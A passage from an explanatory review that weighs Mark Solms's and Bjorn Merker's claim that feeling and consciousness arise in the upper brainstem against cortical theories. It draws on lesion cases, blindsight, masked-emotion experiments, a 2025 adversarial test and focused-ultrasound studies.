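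Partial damage to the PAG in people gives somewhat better evidence about feeling, because patients can describe their symptoms. Sal-Sarria and colleagues link such damage to chronic pain, panic disorder and emotional blunting, so the PAG evidently affects what people feel. Chronic pain and panic disorder involve more unpleasant feeling rather than less, perhaps because the PAG normally also suppresses pain through signals it sends toward the spinal cord. Damage to a structure that only regulated feelings arising elsewhere could produce the same symptoms.

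The most informative patient would be someone who lost the whole PAG on both sides but stayed awake and could talk, or who recovered enough to describe the episode afterward. Solms's theory predicts that this person would have felt nothing and, because he thinks all other experience rests on affect, would not have consciously seen or heard anything either. A credible report of having watched the doctors would be strong evidence against the theory.

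### Losing parts of the cortex

Penfield and Jasper's 1954 book drew on 750 operations for epilepsy. They operated under local anesthetic so they could talk to the patient while stimulating the exposed cortex to work out which areas to spare. Merker reports that they kept talking to the patient as they cut, and that removing even large pieces of cortex never interrupted the patient's consciousness. Penfield and Jasper believed that a patient who lost an entire hemisphere lost certain kinds of information and abilities, but not consciousness itself.

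*Neurophysiological mechanisms of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness* cautions that this was the neurosurgeon's impression, though it was probably sound, since the patients were answering questions. But every patient kept a great deal of cortex. Merker's composite drawing of the largest removals combines three patients, each of whom lost tissue on one side only. The operations show that consciousness does not depend on any of the pieces removed, but not that it would survive without the cortex as a whole, because the remaining tissue may have been enough. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* nevertheless uses the operations, together with the effects of brainstem damage, to conclude that all consciousness ultimately comes from the upper brainstem.

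The operations do count against any theory that ties consciousness to one small region of cortex, and two theories of emotion come close to that. A. D. Craig places feeling in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of each hemisphere that receives signals about the body's interior. Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown emphasize the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Damasio and colleagues reported a patient who still had feelings after losing the insula on both sides. Solms adds that people with severe damage to the insula or the prefrontal lobes often show more emotion than before, which fits the idea that the cortex restrains feelings that arise elsewhere. In the debate with Solms, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor recalled patients who lacked most of their frontal lobes and were fully conscious and good company.

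These patients are a serious problem for the strongest form of Craig's theory. But a person without an insula still has the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, and the cortical areas that map touch and body position. Damasio does not conclude from this case that the cortex is unnecessary. According to Ing and colleagues' summary of his more recent book, he thinks feelings arise from signals from the body, brainstem nuclei and two areas of cortex, including the insula, acting together. He also thinks that consciousness requires images, which depend on the cortex at the sides and back of the brain.

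### The vegetative state

Merker acknowledges that adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides typically enter a persistent vegetative state. Cortical theories appear to predict this outcome, but it is hard to reconcile with the responsive behavior of children who never had much cortex.

Merker replies that massive damage to the cortex also disrupts the brainstem, because many brainstem mechanisms normally receive signals from the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* gives him some support. It compared three groups of patients with cortical lesions: 16 who had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 who had lost it briefly and 64 who had not lost it. No single site in the cortex distinguished the groups. The researchers then used brain scans of 1,000 other people to see how activity at each lesion's location related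 to activity elsewhere in the brain. Lesions were more likely to cause loss of consciousness if they were in areas that tend to be less active when the dorsal brainstem is more active.

This suggests that cortical damage is most dangerous to consciousness when it affects areas connected to the brainstem in a particular way. It does not show that the patients' brainstems had stopped working properly, because the connections were measured in other people's scans. A cortical theorist could say that these areas belong to a circuit that needs both the cortex and the brainstem.

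Merker's reply also raises a problem for the theory, because if an adult's brainstem cannot support consciousness once it loses its input from the cortex, then the brainstem is not enough by itself in adults. Merker and Solms could still say that it can be enough in a brain that developed without a cortex, or that it would be enough in an adult once the shock of the injury had passed. There is some support for the second suggestion in rats and cats, which show fear and anger after losing their cortex in adulthood. It is less convincing for people, who can remain in a vegetative state for years.

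It is also possible that some of these patients feel things but cannot show it. Toker and Monti cite estimates that doctors who do not use a standardized assessment misdiagnose up to 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness. They also report that about a quarter of patients who do not respond at the bedside show signs of preserved thinking in brain scans or electrical recordings. These figures are a good reason not to treat a vegetative diagnosis as proof that someone has no experience. But they give little support to Solms's theory in particular, because the tests detect thinking, which he too assigns to the cortex. A patient with only raw feeling would probably fail these tests.

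### The double dissociation

Solms goes further and concludes from the contrast between the two kinds of damage that the upper brainstem generates consciousness. His argument, made in 2019, is that the one-way dependence of cortical consciousness on the brainstem amounts to a "double dissociation".

Suppose that damage to one brain area leaves someone unable to recognize faces but still able to read, and damage to another area has the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation, and it means the two abilities must depend on at least partly different tissue. The first patient alone would not establish this, because recognizing faces might be harder than reading and suffer first from any injury.

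In Solms's account, damage to the brainstem removes both brainstem arousal and cortical consciousness, while damage to the cortex removes only cortical consciousness. This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require someone who had lost brainstem arousal but kept cortical consciousness, which is impossible under his theory.

Solms's opponents also expect a one-way dependence. The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the deep brainstem nuclei as "enablers" of consciousness that do not provide its content. If he is right, people will lose consciousness when the brainstem fails, but only particular experiences when part of the cortex fails. Ing and colleagues point out that both sides consider the brainstem necessary for consciousness but disagree about whether it is sufficient. Damage to the brainstem can only provide evidence about whether it is necessary.

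Solms also argues that destroying a structure should abolish any function it performs, and that the brainstem passes this test for consciousness while the cortex fails it. But other structures pass too. Toker and Monti report that strokes on both sides of the central thalamus can cause coma, apparently even when they spare the midbrain, and *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that extensive injury to both hemispheres can also cause it. Solms can treat the thalamus as an extension of the reticular activating system, but then the test no longer singles out the brainstem. His claim that the cortex fails rests on the children and animals without a cortex, so the argument can be no stronger than the evidence that they are conscious.

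Koch's side can accept that the brainstem does more than supply power to the cortex. Many of Penfield's contemporaries thought that was roughly all it did. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* recalls that they compared the reticular system to janitors who warm up the classrooms, and it calls this view a fallacy because several chemically distinct systems adjust the thalamus and the cortex. In *Consciousness and the brainstem*, Parvizi and Damasio (2001) held that basic consciousness requires the brainstem nuclei that sense the state of the body, and they found this entirely compatible with the idea that the reticular formation modulates the cortex. The brainstem could thus strongly influence what a person feels without being able to produce the feeling alone.

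### Stimulation

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of awake patients, who can describe the effects. Solms's usual example is a case report by Blomstedt and colleagues of one patient who became severely depressed during an operation. He describes the depression as suicidal and says that such states last as long as the stimulation does. The electrode was stimulating the substantia nigra, but Solms cites the case as an example of what people report when surgeons stimulate the PAG or one of the reticular nuclei. The substantia nigra is a dopamine-producing part of the midbrain that anatomists usually group with the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to select movements. Solms relies on a review by Panksepp for the broader claim about the PAG and the reticular activating system.

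Solms argues that there can be no higher standard of proof that these circuits generate affect, because the patients declare their feelings in words. Their reports are excellent evidence that they felt something, but much poorer evidence about where the feeling arose. Neurons near the electrode send signals to other regions, including the cortex, and the despair might begin only when those signals arrive. Similarly, pressing on a closed eye can make a person see light, but this does not show that the experience of light occurs in the eye.

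Solms answers this partly by citing a PET study by Damasio and colleagues in which people felt intense fear, sadness, anger or joy. By his account, activity peaked in the upper brainstem during these states and fell in the cortex. This makes it less likely that strong emotion requires a general surge of cortical activity. But a less active cortex is still working, and a feeling could depend on the pattern of cortical activity or on a small part of the cortex.

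Solms also replies that the same emotional reactions occur in creatures with no cortex. This would answer the objection if we knew that those creatures felt the emotions. Patients with an intact cortex cannot resolve the question, because both theories predict that they will report the emotion. The theories make different predictions about stimulating the brainstem of someone without a cortex, but that person could not report whether they felt anything.

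### Psychiatric drugs

Solms notes that antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and antipsychotics mostly target serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine, the chemicals of the reticular activating system. He takes the drugs' effects on mood as further evidence that feeling comes from the brainstem.

The chemicals come from the brainstem, but they act wherever the fibers release them, including in the cortex. Many antidepressants slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between neurons throughout the brain. In Solms's own model, these chemicals act largely on cortical neurons, so a theorist who places feeling in the cortex would expect the drugs to change mood too. Antipsychotics also reduce delusions, but few people would infer from this that the brainstem produces beliefs.

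## Experiments on the cortex and the case against Solms

Since both sides accept that consciousness requires the brainstem, cortical theorists have to show that it also requires the cortex. Their best evidence comes from experiments on people with a cortex, and most of it concerns vision.

### Three cortical theories

According to global workspace theory, the brain handles most information unconsciously, in specialized systems that work in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of cortical areas, especially in the prefrontal cortex, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the systems for memory, reasoning and speech. Structures beneath the cortex play a supporting role, for example by keeping the cortex awake.

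Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Its supporters call the measure of this power phi and expect it to be highest in a "hot zone" toward the back of the cortex. In principle, a structure beneath the cortex could also contribute if it were part of a network that was integrated enough.

LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory conflicts with Solms most directly because it is about emotion. They hold that circuits beneath the cortex detect danger and trigger defensive behavior without any feeling of fear, and that fear arises when the cortex forms a further representation of this activity as something happening to oneself. In a passage quoted in *The Four Realms of Existence*, LeDoux adds that nobody experiences this higher-order state itself and that it only makes the lower-order state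 conscious.

A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that LeDoux and Brown's view would probably restrict emotion to humans, although Panksepp found very similar emotional circuits in all mammals. But LeDoux and Brown can accept the similarity, because the dispute is about whether an animal feels anything when those circuits are active.

Solms objects that the workspace and integration theories do not explain why broadcasting or integrating information should feel like anything. Ing and colleagues report him asking why the internet, which does a great deal of both, is not conscious. The objection is reasonable, but his own account of precision leaves much the same gap.

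### Seen and unseen

Much of the evidence for cortical theories comes from experiments in which researchers show people the same picture many times, so briefly or faintly that they see it on some trials and miss it on others. Since the picture stays the same, any difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial may be related to seeing it.

Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* summarizes the main finding. Signals from the eye pass through structures beneath the cortex to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and then spread quickly through higher cortical areas. This first sweep appears to be unconscious. People report seeing something only later, when signals begin to travel back and forth within the cortex.

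*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known weaknesses of the method. First, people usually have to say what they saw, so some of the extra activity may come from reporting. Researchers can avoid this by inferring what people see from involuntary eye movements, and many such studies still find activity in the prefrontal cortex. Second, unconscious processing may also differ between the trials. In an extreme case, if researchers made a picture invisible by asking people to close their eyes, the comparison would reveal the whole visual system, not only the part that matters for consciousness.

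Lau and Passingham tried to remove this second problem in 2006. Their volunteers judged whether a briefly shown shape was a square or a diamond and said whether they had seen it. The researchers varied the delay before a second image masked the shape, and found two conditions in which people judged the shape about equally well but reported seeing it more often in one than in the other. Brain activity differed between these conditions in only one area, in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex. The design is a clear improvement, but experiments of this kind usually produce differences of only a few percentage points in how often people report seeing something.

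Even a perfect version of these experiments would provide little evidence about Solms's central claim. The volunteers are awake and conscious on every trial, whether or not they see the picture. If their brainstems generate a background of feeling, it is present on both kinds of trial, so comparing them cannot isolate it. The experiments can show what makes a particular sight conscious, but not what makes the viewer conscious at all. Sal-Sarria and colleagues accept that, for perception, the evidence fits cortical theories.

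### Blindsight and Michel's argument

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet they can often tell shapes apart there, detect movement and even sort faces by emotional expression.

A skeptic might suspect that they simply see faintly and are reluctant to say so. Two findings that Freeman and colleagues describe count against this. The first compares two ways of testing whether someone can detect a light. In a yes/no test, the person says whether a light appeared in a single interval. In a forced choice, the light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to pick one. Having two intervals to compare helps, and the standard mathematical account of such judgments predicts by how much:

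d′ (forced choice) = √2 × d′ (yes/no)

Here d′ measures how well someone distinguishes the light from its absence. A person who scores 1 on the yes/no test should score about 1.41 on the forced-choice test. In blindsight, the yes/no score is much lower than you would expect from the forced-choice score.

The second finding comes from a blindsight patient known as G.Y., who was right 75% of the time on one visual task. When he could bet on his answers, he did not reliably bet on the correct ones and hold back on the wrong ones, so he apparently could not tell when he was right. Blindsight is therefore good evidence that vision can guide behavior without awareness of seeing.

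Matthias Michel applies these findings to other species. Unconscious processes drive most human behavior, and conscious sight seems to need a certain kind of cortical activity. He infers that animals with a similar brain organization probably have similar awareness, and that other animals probably do not. He therefore attributes consciousness to mammals and to birds, which have a forebrain region that functions like a cortex, but not to fish or insects. Children with hydranencephaly might likewise react to the world without experiencing it.

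This is another reason not to treat responsive behavior as proof of experience, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that experience is absent. G.Y. lost one part of a visual system that had developed around the cortex, whereas a fish has a midbrain that evolved to handle most of its vision. By including birds, Michel also allows that experience does not require cortical tissue, only something that does the same job. If that job is choosing between needs, as Solms thinks, the midbrain may be able to do it.

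Freeman and colleagues point out that a feature common to all vertebrates more likely evolved once, in a shared ancestor, than many times. The mammalian cortex differs greatly from the corresponding tissue in birds and reptiles, so older structures might support experience in all three groups, perhaps together with the newer ones. But this argument works only if all vertebrates are conscious, which Michel denies.

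Blindsight is harder to reconcile with Merker's view than with Solms's. Researchers usually attribute some of the remaining vision to the superior colliculus, whose maps Merker regards as the beginnings of an experienced world. If those maps were enough for a crude experience of space, one might expect patients to report it. Merker could reply that the part of the brain that produces speech has no access to that experience, but this is hard to test. Solms can accept that the colliculus works unconsciously because he places feeling in the PAG.

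### Recovery from coma

Anil Seth raises a different objection in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (2021), his review of Solms's book. He says that activity in cortical networks is the best guide to whether someone is recovering from coma or the vegetative state, and that the large body of work on this conflicts with Solms's conclusions.

More recent evidence mostly supports him about the cortex, though it also points to a large role for deeper structures. Toker and Monti report that vegetative patients often have disrupted metabolism in the frontal and parietal cortex. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, paradoxically improves some patients' condition, and brain scans show prefrontal areas becoming active again when it does. Amantadine, which boosts dopamine, increases metabolism across wide areas of cortex in minimally conscious patients. Toker and Monti explain these effects by a circuit that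 joins the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, with the brainstem providing arousal.

*Ultrasonic Deep Brain Neuromodulation in Acute Disorders of Consciousness* tested part of this circuit directly. Researchers aimed ultrasound at the central thalamus of 11 patients soon after a severe brain injury. The patients became significantly more responsive over the following week, and activity in the frontal cortex and basal ganglia fell during the stimulation. However, the researchers compared each patient with their own earlier condition, and people often improve without treatment soon after an injury.

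Doctors have no way to measure feeling, which makes the link between the cortex and recovery weaker evidence against Solms. They judge recovery by whether a patient can follow a command, use an object or communicate, so they could miss raw feeling that returned earlier, just as they could miss it in a vegetative patient.

Seth also objects to Solms's mathematics. Neuroscientists usually associate precision adjustments with attention, which is different from consciousness. Blindsight supports Seth's objection, since patients can attend to things in their blind field without reporting that they see them. Solms can answer that only precision adjustments that serve the body's needs are felt.

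### Can a feeling be unconscious?

Solms's main reply to this evidence is that researchers should have started with feeling, which he thinks cannot be unconscious, rather than vision. If they had, he told Scientific American, "there would have been no mystery to begin with".

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested whether an emotional reaction can occur without any feeling. In the first of two studies, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then classified neutral faces as male or female. Just before each neutral face, a happy, angry or neutral one appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight trials, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt. Before or after these ratings, they received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked.

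Thirsty students drank more than twice as much after hidden smiles as after hidden frowns, according to a Scientific American news report. The faces had no detectable effect on how the students said they felt. When asked afterward to pick out the hidden faces, the students were right 51.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In the second study, the faces changed how much thirsty people would pay for the drink, and a more detailed, 20-adjective mood questionnaire again showed no change in feeling.

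In *Unconscious emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge (2004) conclude that emotion can be genuinely unconscious. They also think that the brain systems behind basic emotional reactions evolved before those for conscious awareness, which is nearly the reverse of Solms's view.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett interprets the results differently. In her discussion of affective realism in *How Emotions Are Made*, she argues that people do feel such reactions but do not know what caused them. This would explain why someone might not connect a good mood with a hidden smile. It does not explain why the mood ratings stayed the same, because Winkielman and colleagues asked people only how they felt, not why. The ratings could still have missed a small change in feeling. The first study divided 39 people among different faces, and only the thirsty participants showed the effect, so the groups were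 very small. A second round of trials with the opposite expressions had no significant effect.

The experiments suggest that emotional reactions can be unconscious, but they cannot refute Solms's premise. He can reply that if the students felt nothing, the process that changed their drinking was not a feeling. That reply is consistent, but it shows that the premise is a definition rather than a finding, so the premise cannot settle whether people feel the activity in the PAG.

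### The 2025 test of two cortical theories

Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed in advance on an experiment that could count against either. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). The images were easy to see and stayed on screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who favored neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

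Both theories made some correct predictions. The researchers could tell from electrodes in the posterior cortex whether a person was shown a face or an object, with more than 95% accuracy and for about as long as the image lasted, as integrated information theory predicted. They could also tell from the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theory predicted, but with only about 70% accuracy and for a few tenths of a second.

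Each theory also failed on an important point. Integrated information theory predicted that areas in the posterior cortex would stay synchronized throughout the experience, but they did not. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, because the person's experience changes then. The researchers found no second burst, although the region had responded strongly when the image appeared. They also found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object the person was looking at.

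These failures do not help Solms much. Every prediction was about the cortex, and the experiment did not test a brainstem theory. Another theory of the cortex might still be right. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up in monkeys and mice that will test the same two theories.

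Solms has a stronger complaint, that researchers have built their theories of consciousness largely without studying feeling. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, examined a sample of experiments relevant to these theories. By their main count, none used pleasant or unpleasant content. By their most generous count, 6 of 57 did. They chose the sample for its relevance, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, but it supports Solms's claim.

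### Ultrasound and the thalamus

Until recently, researchers could not stimulate deep parts of a healthy person's brain without surgery. They can now use focused ultrasound, which sends pressure waves through the skull and concentrates them on a small target. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 meters per second, so at 500,000 cycles per second its wavelength is about 3 millimeters, roughly the size of the smallest spot the beam can be focused on.

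In November 2025, *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* reported the effects of stimulating four regions of the thalamus while people tried to recognize barely visible objects. Intense stimulation of the lower front region made people better at recognizing the objects. Intense stimulation of any of the four regions made people worse at categorizing them.

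This is evidence that the thalamus helps shape what people see, but it does not by itself support the brainstem claim. The thalamus lies above the midbrain and constantly exchanges signals with the cortex. The region that improved recognition has especially strong connections to networks in the frontal and parietal cortex, so the stimulation may have worked by changing cortical activity. Workspace theory would predict such an effect. The study also measured vision rather than feeling.

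*Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, 2026) examines a region closer to the reticular activating system, the central thalamus, which links that system to the cortex. The study's 27 volunteers pressed a button whenever a counter appeared. After ultrasound meant to suppress the central thalamus, they responded about 9 milliseconds more slowly than after a sham session, and their odds of a lapse in attention were 64% higher. The result confirms that this region affects alertness, but both sides already accept that consciousness requires alertness.

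### Positions in between

Damasio agrees with Solms that there is no consciousness without feeling, but he thinks consciousness requires the cortex as well as the brainstem. On his view, feelings make the images that the cortex supplies belong to someone. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite Damasio in support of a brainstem origin. He agrees with them that bodily feeling is important, but according to Ing and colleagues' summary of his 2021 book, his view of the cortex is closer to the mainstream.

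The ALARM theory supports more of Solms's view. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) distinguish basic arousal, a simple form of consciousness, from the focused attention of everyday life and from awareness of oneself. A creature in basic arousal is not only awake but also sensitive to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings. They think the upper brainstem and thalamus can support basic arousal without the cortex, but that the other two forms need the cortex.

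On their account, basic arousal evolved as an alarm. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling the pain. The pain that follows keeps the person from using the hand while it heals, and one such experience may teach them to avoid the stove. This is a plausible explanation of what pain is for, but like Solms's account of feeling, it leaves open whether an unconscious signal could have done the same.

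Their evidence is not fully independent of Solms's, because they too rely on children with hydranencephaly and on cats without a cortex. They add an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus woke anesthetized macaques. The animals reacted to pain and other stimuli but could not do tasks that required focused attention. This may be a good example of a simple form of consciousness, but the macaques had an intact cortex, so the experiment does not show that such consciousness can occur without one.

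Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne have also become more open to the idea. Their 2022 review of theories of consciousness mentioned structures beneath the cortex in one sentence of a sidebar. Bayne now finds it plausible that consciousness serves to integrate an animal's needs in real time and that fairly simple animals have it. Seth still leans toward the cortex, but told Scientific American that he "wouldn't be terribly surprised" if the subcortex alone supported some basic forms of consciousness. He thinks the evidence does not yet fully support either side.

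### Tests that could change minds

Freeman and Michel disagree about where consciousness arises, but they have proposed ultrasound experiments together with Odegaard and Yoo. In one, researchers would suppress the prefrontal cortex on both sides in healthy people and look for signs of blindsight. If people could still choose the interval in which a stimulus appeared, but more often denied seeing anything or could no longer tell when they were right, this would support theories that give the prefrontal cortex a central role in consciousness.

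Another proposal addresses the problem that a feeling caused by deep brain stimulation may arise somewhere other than at the electrode. Stimulating the amygdala, a structure beneath the cortex, can cause fear, anger or joy. Researchers could give people a task that engages the amygdala and use ultrasound to suppress the regions that receive its signals, one at a time. If suppressing one of these regions made the fear disappear, amygdala activity alone would not be enough for fear.

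According to NeurologyLive (2025), the researchers plan to begin with vision and then look for the circuits that produce pain, which is closer to Solms's theory. *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human* describes a controlled study in which stimulating the front of the thalamus with ultrasound raised the temperature at which people began to feel pain. Freeman and colleagues list the PAG among the parts of the pain system that ultrasound studies have yet to explore. The PAG would be difficult to target because the focus of the beam can be tens of millimeters long and the PAG lies next to parts of the reticular activating system. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict whether a given pattern of ultrasound will excite or suppress neurons.

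Michel says he would reconsider if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it while researchers stimulated a structure beneath the cortex. "I would be blown away," he says. A committed cortical theorist could still suggest that the stimulation had worked through cortex the injury had spared. The experiment would be more convincing if the pain returned even while a second beam suppressed the remaining cortical areas that respond to pain.
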